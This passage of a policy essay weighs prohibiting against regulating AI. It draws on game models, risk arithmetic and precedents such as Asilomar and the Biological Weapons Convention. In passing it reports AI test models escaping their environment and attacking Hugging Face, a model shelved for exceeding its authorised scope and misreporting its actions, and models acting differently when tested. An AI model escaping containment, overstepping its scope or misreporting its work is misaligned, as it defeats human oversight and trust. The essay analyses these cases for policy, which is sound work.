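Howard could reply that testing a model is a way of using it, but then a use rule would have to tell developers how to run their laboratories, which is what Howard and Perault want to avoid.

Rules on use aren't always lighter, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the EU AI Act and the American state bills that followed it put much of the burden on businesses that adopt AI. This can deter adoption and so hurt developers too. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, endorses the view that regulating by use sounds friendlier to markets but often covers far more.

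Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the five to ten American companies that build the most advanced systems. The law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, which would exempt the startups Perault worries about. This threshold might also remain useful longer than one based on the cost of a single model. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model based on an earlier one, whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A company's total research spending would also include the work that makes a cheap final run possible.

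The venture capital firm has since accepted some rules for developers. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but it would also make developers of the more powerful models disclose basic facts, such as who built a model and what it is for. It suggests a federal office could test for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological attacks and evading human control. But it doesn't specify what should happen if a model has one of these abilities, which is when a legislator would most need to choose between a requirement and a prohibition.

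### Why a weak rule on users can lower safety

A rule that applies only to the businesses using a model can also change how its developer behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), using a game with three players: a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a field such as medicine.

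The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The generalist builds the model, choosing how safe and how capable to make it, and the specialist decides how far to improve it. If either company refuses to take part, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, only safety matters, and customers pay more for a safer product. The companies' profits are

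generalist: δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety level the generalist reaches, and β₁ is the safety level of the finished product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, and the generalist's share of that revenue is δ. c₀ and c₁ determine what safety work costs each company. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

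The table works this out for invented values, with r at 4, both costs at 1 and the revenue split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Level the generalist reaches | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 3 for the specialist | 0.55 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 1.5 for the generalist, 3 for the specialist | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

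With no rule, the product reaches a safety level of 2. When the law requires the specialist to reach 1.6, the generalist can save money by stopping its own safety work and leaving the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The product then ends up less safe than it was without the rule. A strict minimum of 3 raises safety, but the generalist does only enough work to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

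Rules on both companies work better because each company pays for its own safety work but has to share the extra revenue it brings. Without regulation, both therefore do less safety work than would benefit them jointly. When the law binds both, each can count on the other's effort, and in the example both earn more than they would without regulation. In Laufer and colleagues' own illustration, which has three specialists, a safety minimum for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields, while minimums for everyone raise safety without reducing performance.

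This is a model, so we can't use it to estimate how often real rules backfire. It assumes that the regulator can see exactly how safe a product is and that customers will pay for safety. If customers won't pay, the generalist has no reason to do safety work, so there is none for a weak rule on specialists to discourage. Still, the model gives a plausible reason why a light rule on users could be worse than no rule.

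### Building capacity or resilience first

Other writers accept some rules for developers but want governments to learn more before they forbid anything. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) assume that AI at least as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with so many military uses will need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the institutions for it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later.

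Under their plan, companies would report safety information to the government, publish the less sensitive parts and let auditors check their claims. The law would protect employees who warn of dangers. Governments would test models, help companies protect model weights from theft and hire many more experts. Developers might have to do very little. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the US government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

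Winter and Bullock oppose both bans and strict licensing, mainly because governments predict technology badly and find it hard to undo their mistakes. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would keep developing it and advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

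Suppose that in the invented example, if no safeguard works, a well-prepared government has an 80% chance of finding this out in time to stop the project. Allowing the technology would then lose 2 on average in that case, instead of 10. A legislator should allow it for now unless the chance that no safeguard works exceeds 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. The limit was 47% when the government could not stop the project in time.

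This is a strong argument for building capacity, but a government also needs the power to stop a project once it knows that it should. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish opponents, though they acknowledge that the classic catastrophe scenarios call for quick executive action. They do support rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, and a legislature could write a halt into such a rule in advance. Otherwise, a government might discover that no safeguard works and then have to wait for a new law.

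Winter and Bullock also say that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway. That seems right, since a government enforcing a prohibition would need inspectors, informants and technical experts too.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, has more basic doubts about controlling development. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) considers rules on domestic use workable but sees three obstacles to restraining development worldwide. The first is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a company training a model on rented computers looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. The second is that countries tend to act in their own interest and break agreements that become expensive, as many have with climate targets, and AI brings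 military power as well as wealth. The third is that AI has so many benefits. Cancer doctors, farmers and teachers would all lose something under lasting restraint, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long.

Koonin would require American laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and accidents, which a government body could examine confidentially. The government would also strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, pay for research into how models work internally and try to keep the United States in the lead.

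The first two obstacles would also hinder an international requirement. A country that can hide a training run can also hide that it skipped the safety tests. Koonin doesn't say that requirements are better whatever the facts, and supports targeted international agreements, modelled on the chemical weapons ban, against AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Koonin thinks prohibitions could work there because the harm is severe, the benefits are few and compliance is easier to verify. The paper's own reasoning gives reason to doubt that compliance would be easier to verify, since a program that designs toxins may be easier to hide than a giant training run.

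Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on controlling who has the models or on making the models safe. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. They also want to reform institutions, and they expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They think slowing AI down can provide useful time, but that people who merely defend existing arrangements hold back progress, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

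Resilience affects the choice of policy by reducing the loss. If it cut the loss in the example from 100 to 40, requirements would score 10 − 8 = 2 even if no safeguard on the technology worked, and a prohibition would still score 0. With a 20% risk, requirements score higher than a prohibition as long as resilience brings the loss below 50. This may be the best argument that requirements are always better, because it removes the counterexample.

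Whether it can do so depends on the harm. Banks can refund victims of fraud, and a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack. It is much harder to see what would limit the damage if people lost control of a system more capable than themselves, and extinction would be irreversible. Slow adoption by organisations may also delay the benefits of AI more than its harms. A hospital may need years to adopt a new AI system, but the models that attacked Hugging Face could do so without anyone adopting them first.

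### Whether anyone can check a requirement

An inspector can easily find out whether a company ran a safety test, but it is harder to know what passing the test proves. If a tester runs n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing with that confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Even a model that passed this test could fail almost 100 times a day if it had 100 million uses a day.

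The trials also have to resemble real use. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a single test before release can't do this for a general-purpose system, because nobody can foresee every setting it will operate in, or what it will do with tools that don't exist yet. Koonin has similar doubts about making release depend on tests. The Fortune article proposes evaluating systems continuously in real use, much as governments supervise drivers and doctors. Regulators would notice many faults sooner that way, but only after release, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Test results are also weaker evidence when models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

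Procedures are easier to check than safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear while a model is still in training, when developers find it hardest to detect them, so they would regulate how a company works as well as what its models can do. An inspector could have seen that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models that attacked Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier believe that controls available at the time might have contained those models, which supports setting requirements. But they add that a powerful enough model might escape from the best test environment anyone can now build. A company could then follow every procedure, pass inspection and still be unsafe.

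By comparison, an inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs only has to establish whether a run took place. That can be difficult if the developer is hiding it, but the inspector doesn't have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

A conditional prohibition, which forbids the technology until its maker has proved it safe, depends most heavily on such judgements. In the first two rows of the opening table, if the authority could tell whether safeguards work, this policy would score 9 when they do and 0 when they don't, minus the cost of the proof. It would then be almost as good as the better policy in each case. But if the authority wrongly approved half of all unsafe projects, the policy would score −5 when safeguards don't work.

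In September 2026, a safety standard stopped a major release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model able to do more complex tasks with less human help, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company then confirmed it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one on whether it reported its actions accurately.

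So tests can find a worrying fault before the public gets a model, and a company may give up a product because of them. This is evidence against the view that safety standards are only paperwork. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, and a rival with a lower standard might have released the same model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

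The US government had no general system for making that decision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with transparency. Koonin reports that a federal order from June 2026 invites laboratories to share models with government evaluators but states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. A legal standard for release would still have applied only after OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra and run it in tests.

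A government that took over such decisions would need people who can run these tests and challenge a company's interpretation of the results. Winter and Bullock report that the United States and the European Union struggle to hire them, partly because private companies can pay many times a government salary. Without such staff, officials enforcing a safety standard would have to rely largely on what the company told them.

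## The claim that prohibition fails once a capability is widely available

Opponents of prohibition argue that banning a widespread capability only leaves it to reckless people. A government can post an inspector in each laboratory if only two in the world can make something, but a ban on something any graduate student can make may stop everyone except the people the government most wants to stop.

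The classic versions of this argument mostly concern nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Some of these machines could copy themselves, so one that escaped or was released on purpose might multiply until it had destroyed much of life on Earth.

### Four ways to stop research

In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on nanotechnology, Drexler considered how people might stop research on nanotechnology and advanced AI. Individual researchers could refuse to do the work, but others would continue it. A country or an alliance could outlaw it, but a more repressive state might then get the technology first. Drexler thought this would be worse than unilateral nuclear disarmament, because a state can't occupy territory or rule people with nuclear weapons, and a disarmed population can still resist. A state with advanced nanotechnology or AI could rule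 or exterminate any country that had given them up.

A worldwide ban seemed more promising, but also hard to define and even harder to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which set them apart from other technology. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI. Each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors would also be looking for microscopic machines and intangible software, and could never be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough.

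The remaining option is to impose the ban by force. One power would have to conquer every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, then refrain from developing the technology itself and watch the whole world forever. If it became less vigilant, the threat would emerge in secret, and the ban would have prevented open work on defences.

In the chapter, Drexler still recommended "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until people are ready for them, and wanted activists to guide progress instead of trying to halt it. The first developers could, for example, hand out limited machines that make houses or cars but not weapons, so that few people would have reason to invent their own. They could also destroy the records of how they built the first machines. Drexler expected these tactics to fail eventually, because some people want power, and thought that only "policing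 on a totalitarian scale" could hold others back indefinitely. In the meantime, the developers would build "active shields", automated defences that work somewhat like an immune system.

### Relinquishment and its critics

Dertouzos attacked Bill Joy's call to give up some research as arrogant. Joy had read Drexler's book and found some of its safeguards naive. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) objected that a shield strong enough to protect all life might malfunction and attack it, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

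Joy agreed that these technologies would spread easily. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, at least for a time, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to make an engineered plague or a self-copying machine. Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible. It would need a much larger version of the system used for biological weapons, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. The biological weapons treaty is a weak precedent, however, because it has no inspectorate.

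Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepts the danger but argues that abandoning a broad field would push it underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He supports narrow bans, including one on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment and another on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Under the second ban, each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil and Joy therefore disagreed mainly about how broad a prohibition should be.

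The philosopher Max More opposed relinquishment more strongly. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and called the prospect of coercive enforcement a "frightening dystopia". He argued that if only some people gave up the technology, responsible people would be defenceless against hateful and authoritarian ones. He wanted open societies to develop it faster and to work on protection against its misuse.

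Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, made the boldest version of this claim in a June 2000 interview. According to the excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He argued that if it is 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% will develop the technology.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a milder argument about AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call nonproliferation, or trying to keep a capability from spreading, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

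### What the argument assumes

To show that a ban is useless, Merkle has to assume all of the following:

- Many people or organisations can build the technology.
- Some of them will evade the ban.
- The evaders will be the least careful builders.
- The evaders will do as much harm as everybody would have done without a ban.

The number of possible developers differs between technologies and changes over time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that controlling which AI systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. When there are many developers, some will almost certainly evade a ban, but the extent of evasion depends on what they would gain. Kurzweil stressed that many separate projects were pursuing nanotechnology, and Joy pointed out that companies were developing these technologies for profit. A company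 can't openly sell a banned product, so most of those projects would probably stop if nanotechnology were banned.

People who evade a ban would plausibly be less careful. Someone who ignores a ban may also ignore safety advice, and a hidden laboratory can't ask outsiders to check its work. But it would have less money, fewer staff and worse equipment, which could keep it from building anything dangerous.

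In an exchange with Kurzweil, Dertouzos argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. A ban would worsen the ratio among those who still have the technology, as Merkle and More feared. But the danger depends on the number of reckless builders, not their share of the total. If 97 careful builders stop, the three reckless ones who remain are no more dangerous than before, unless the careful ones were protecting everybody else.

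### How much danger one evader leaves

Suppose n builders each have a chance p of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 builders each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If a ban stops 99 of them and the last becomes ten times as reckless, the chance falls to 10%. Merkle's own figure, a ban that is 99.99% effective, gives a similar result. With 10,000 builders who each have a 0.01% chance, the overall chance is again 63%. The ban would leave one builder, whose chance would be only 1% even if that builder became 100 times as reckless.

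A ban can backfire if enough people evade it. If ten people evade it and each has a 10% chance of causing the harm, the total risk is 65%, slightly more than the original 63%. When the individual risks are small, a ban stops reducing the total risk roughly when the share of builders who evade it, multiplied by how many times more dangerous they become, reaches 1.

This calculation assumes that the ban itself makes the evaders reckless, for instance because they have to work in secret. If the last builder would have had a 10% chance of causing a disaster even without a ban, the overall risk without a ban is 67%, and the ban reduces it to 10%.

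The result also depends on how dangerous each builder is. In this table, the evaders are exactly as careful as everyone else.

| Each builder's chance of causing a disaster | 100 builders, no ban | One evader | Five evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 50% | 97% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 99% | almost 100% |

Merkle is nearly right about the bottom row, where a single builder is almost sure to cause a disaster. In the 50% row, one evader still leaves an even chance of disaster, which is terrible but better than near-certainty.

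The table treats two disasters as no worse than one, which makes sense for human extinction, but most harms add up across disasters. If each builder might cause an accident that kills 100 people, stopping 99 of 100 equally careful builders prevents 99% of the expected deaths, whichever row of the table applies.

But the builders' risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no existing method can control a superintelligence, and that otherwise control is easy. The first builder then creates all of the danger and the other 99 add none, so a ban achieves nothing if even one builder evades it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rests on a similar view, that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. Its proponents conclude that enforcement must be global, while Merkle would conclude that enforcement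 is pointless.

But even in this case an imperfect ban can help, because it may stop everyone. If each of the 100 builders has a 1% chance of evading the ban, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. The ban therefore lowers the overall danger from 50% to 32%. Merkle overlooks this possibility by assuming that the ban will certainly fail.

Limiting how many people have a dangerous technology can also give a civilisation much longer to find a defence, though it doesn't make the civilisation safe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation survives once some of its members can destroy it, based on how many have the technology and how likely each is to use it. If 100 people have it and each has a 1% chance of using it in any year, the civilisation has an even chance of lasting about eight months. If only one person has it, the figure is 69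 years.

### Evaders can ignore requirements too

A builder who secretly defies a ban can also secretly skip a required safety test, and a country that hides its training runs can evade either kind of rule. Max More conceded that less cautious developers would refuse even the narrow limits Ray Kurzweil accepted. Evasion weakens every rule that depends on builders' obedience, so it isn't enough by itself to show that requirements are better than prohibition. For this reason, More relied on defences instead.

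Supporters of requirements can answer that fewer people will evade a rule that is easier to obey. A company that would move its work abroad or hide it to escape a ban might accept a month of tests. Suppose that under a requirement, 99 of 100 builders comply, which cuts each one's chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.1%, while the one evader has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then 18%. Under a ban, it would be 10% with one such evader, 19% with two and 41% with five, so the requirement is slightly safer if the ban leads even one more builder to evade it.

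The safeguards also have to work. If they only halve the risk from each builder who complies, the total danger under the requirement is 45%, and a ban with five evaders is better. A government choosing between the rules would need to estimate how well the safeguards work and how many more people would defy a ban than would defy the requirement.

Whether a ban works also depends on how easily inspectors can catch evaders. Joy observed that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. A broad ban doesn't require inspectors to judge safeguards, so it can be easier to enforce than the narrow bans Kurzweil preferred, but it gives up more benefits.

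### Using a delay to build defences

A ban that is sure to fail eventually may still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose 100 people are about to gain a capability, and each independently has a 1% chance of using it to carry out a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%. If a ban delays them for two years, and defenders use that time to find ways to stop nine attacks in ten, the chance falls to about 10%. If nobody improves the defences during the delay, it is still about 63% when the ban fails.

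In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help hospitals and power companies secure their networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. Better forecasts would also lengthen it by letting people start preparing earlier.

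Toner opposes indefinite attempts to prevent such capabilities from spreading, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. If nuclear weapons had likewise required less and less uranium over time, inspectors would eventually have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

However, Toner limits this argument to misuse. The most advanced systems at any given time still need enormous computing clusters, so governments may be able to restrict who builds them. People have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Toner's case against nonproliferation therefore doesn't count against a ban on superintelligence, at least while only a few developers could build it. If methods kept improving, smaller developers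 could eventually build it too.

People disagree about how long a ban can delay the spread of a capability. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on access to AI models would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are so close behind the best ones. They would work on resilience instead, though they accept that tests before release could give defenders useful time. A few months may be enough to repair known software flaws but probably not to develop and manufacture a new vaccine. The extra time would be much less useful if Joy was right that defences against these technologies are impossible or too dangerous.

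A delay can make the eventual danger worse. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, lists as one argument against a moratorium on creating them that they might then appear when far more computing power is available, which would raise the stakes. The same could happen with superintelligence if a moratorium stopped large training runs but let companies keep accumulating chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting both hardware and research on algorithms, because progress in either can make up for limits on the other.

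### Acting before the capability spreads

Merkle's objection is weaker when few groups can build the technology. If three laboratories can build it and each has a 1% chance of evading a ban, there is a 97% chance that none does, compared with 37% for 100 laboratories. Someone who expects a capability to spread, and thinks bans fail once it has, therefore has a reason to support an early ban.

Joy wanted people to stop developing risky technologies before the ideas behind them got out, because anyone can copy an idea, whereas uranium has to be mined. The model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which Joy attributed to the realisation that they would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. In this case the ease of copying was a reason not to build the weapons at all, whereas Merkle and More treated it as a reason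 not to bother with a ban.

Two recent works apply similar reasoning to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that if present trends continue, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough. *The Closing Window* recommends acting now so that governments don't lose the option of restraint.

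Acting early has its own difficulties. Collingridge's dilemma applies, because a government that acts while there are few builders also has the least evidence of harm. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much. Drexler's problem of where to draw the line is also hardest when the dangerous version is still many small, profitable steps away. And an early ban gets harder to enforce as chips and methods improve and more people become able to break it, so its supporters need a plan for using the time it gives them.

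These objections are serious, but they concern evidence and definitions and don't show that evasion makes prohibition futile. Someone who calls a ban premature when three companies can build a technology, and hopeless once 100 can, should be able to say when in between a ban would have been justified. If there is no such point, they must object to the ban for some reason other than how widely the technology has spread.

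### What a prohibition may cost that requirements do not

A ban may stop research that would have protected people. Drexler expected that engineers would need machines advanced enough to make dangerous replicators before they could build shields against them. Merkle similarly argued, in an opinion piece quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, that the best protection against deliberate abuse comes from a clear understanding of the technology.

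This could reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose the 100 legal builders, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, also develop a defence that prevents 19 out of 20 disasters, whoever causes them. Without a ban, the chance of a disaster is then about 5%. If a ban stops 99% of builders but leaves one reckless evader and no defence, the chance is 10%, so the ban makes matters worse. This is the strongest case for Merkle's conclusion, but it requires a very effective defence that nobody could develop without the banned technology. Many of the measures Toner suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't need more advanced AI.

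A ban could exempt defensive research. Drexler imagined sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would let anyone experiment with replicators and would destroy their contents if someone tried to open them. AI developers have nothing as secure. OpenAI's test models, for example, broke out and attacked Hugging Face. An exemption would also let people evade the ban by claiming their work is defensive, since offensive and defensive work can look alike.

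A ban may also leave governments knowing less about who is building the technology. A company that obeys a reporting rule tells officials about its projects and accidents. If a ban drives the same company underground, it has a reason to hide both, even when its neighbours need a warning. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists the lower safety standards of underground work among the risks of a moratorium. The most reckless builders would probably have ignored the reporting rule too, so the government loses information only about those who would obey a requirement but defy a ban. Protecting employees who report illegal projects could recover some of that information.

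Drexler also warned that campaigns to suppress research would alienate researchers who share the campaigners' concerns. That could be damaging in AI, where governments already struggle to hire technical experts.

The most serious drawback of prohibition may be the power needed to enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that try to stop the spread of AI capabilities to demand more and more control. Governments might first restrict open-weight models, and then limit paid access to capable models, require approval for every release or restrict researchers' movement between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

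But requirements can be intrusive too. Kurzweil's alternative to a broad ban included computer-assisted surveillance by the police. A government that required a safety test for every model on every laptop would have to monitor as many people as one that banned those models. A rule that applies only to a few large data centres, whether it is a ban or a safety standard, can be enforced without monitoring everyone else's computers.

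## What happened when earlier technologies were prohibited or regulated

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, and the results give some evidence on when a prohibition is justified. The disputes were mainly about whether requirements would be enough, whether a ban would work, and how much people would lose from a ban.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside a living cell. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a method for joining and copying DNA that was simple enough for any well-equipped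 molecular biology laboratory to use.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary and had no penalties, but as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

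The pause ended for most experiments in February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, would stay off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. That year Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama supplied a suitably weak strain, which needed a nutrient missing from the human gut and died easily on contact with bile.

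Researchers then tested the original fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The rules became looser from 1978 and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this research. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

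Asilomar is the best-known case of a requirement successfully replacing a prohibition. But the danger turned out to be small, so the lack of disasters doesn't prove that the containment rules would have stopped a dangerous organism. Asilomar is better evidence for the value of a short moratorium. Scientists gave up a few months of work, used the time to design precautions, and could still have stopped the research if they had found serious risks.

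The conditions for regulating recombinant DNA research were also unusually favourable. Researchers could do the feared experiments in a sealed room, whereas OpenAI's test models got outside their isolated test environment. Most of the scientists depended on a few public funders, who could enforce the rules by withdrawing grants. There was also hardly any industry to object, since Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, only in 1976.

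### Mirror-image bacteria

The solution from Asilomar may not work for mirror-image bacteria, which scientists are now trying to stop before anyone creates them. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but nature mostly uses one. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror-image bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed.

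In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to this one. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror-image cells.

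No laboratory could make a mirror-image bacterium, and scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed that mirror-image life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders not pay for the work. This is a moratorium, because a laboratory could not proceed just by taking its own precautions. The scientists did not think weakened strains would be safe enough, because somebody could remove the weaknesses once the bacterium existed. People can similarly remove the safeguards from an open-weight AI model.

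People would also lose few benefits under the moratorium. Mirror-image molecules might make longer-lasting medicines, because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down, but chemists can make such molecules without a living mirror-image organism. Like the scientists, someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence can claim that no requirement is good enough, but they can't claim that people would lose few benefits.

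UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can advise governments but not bind them, has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium too. Scientists still disagree about how early to stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would help produce new medicines but would also be a large step towards a complete mirror-image bacterium. Some researchers would stop before building one, while others think this would give up useful work to avoid a distant danger. Drexler foresaw the same difficulty in deciding where to stop with nanotechnology.

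The proposal shows that experts can agree on a prohibition before anyone can build the technology. It is not yet known whether such a prohibition will be obeyed, because nobody has been able to violate it.

### Biological weapons

The ban on biological weapons has been tested for much longer. Germs can spread far beyond their target, even back to the attacker's side. Several governments had biological weapons programmes by the 1960s, and many others could have started one, because the equipment resembles that of a vaccine factory.

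The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. It allows them to keep germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so an inspector would often have to judge what a laboratory intended, but the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can turn to the UN Security Council, according to Scharre and Lamberth (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there.

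The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The convention had no inspections, so neither side could reassure the other that it was complying, and cooperation in a stag hunt requires that reassurance.

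One of the world's two strongest military powers evaded the ban for nearly 20 years, which is a serious failure. By Merkle's all-or-nothing standard, the ban was worthless. But more than 180 states have joined the convention, and only a few have faced credible accusations of breaking it. With fewer programmes, an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk is less likely. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful arms control agreements despite its violators.

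It is harder to say how much of this success is due to the law. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, reports that the United States had concluded these weapons were of limited military use, and that many people attribute the relative success of the bans on biological and chemical weapons to the weapons' limited usefulness. Some governments may have complied only because they had little interest in the weapons.

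States tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose military and commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, so the problem can be solved for at least some weapons that a factory could hide.

### What made weapons bans hold

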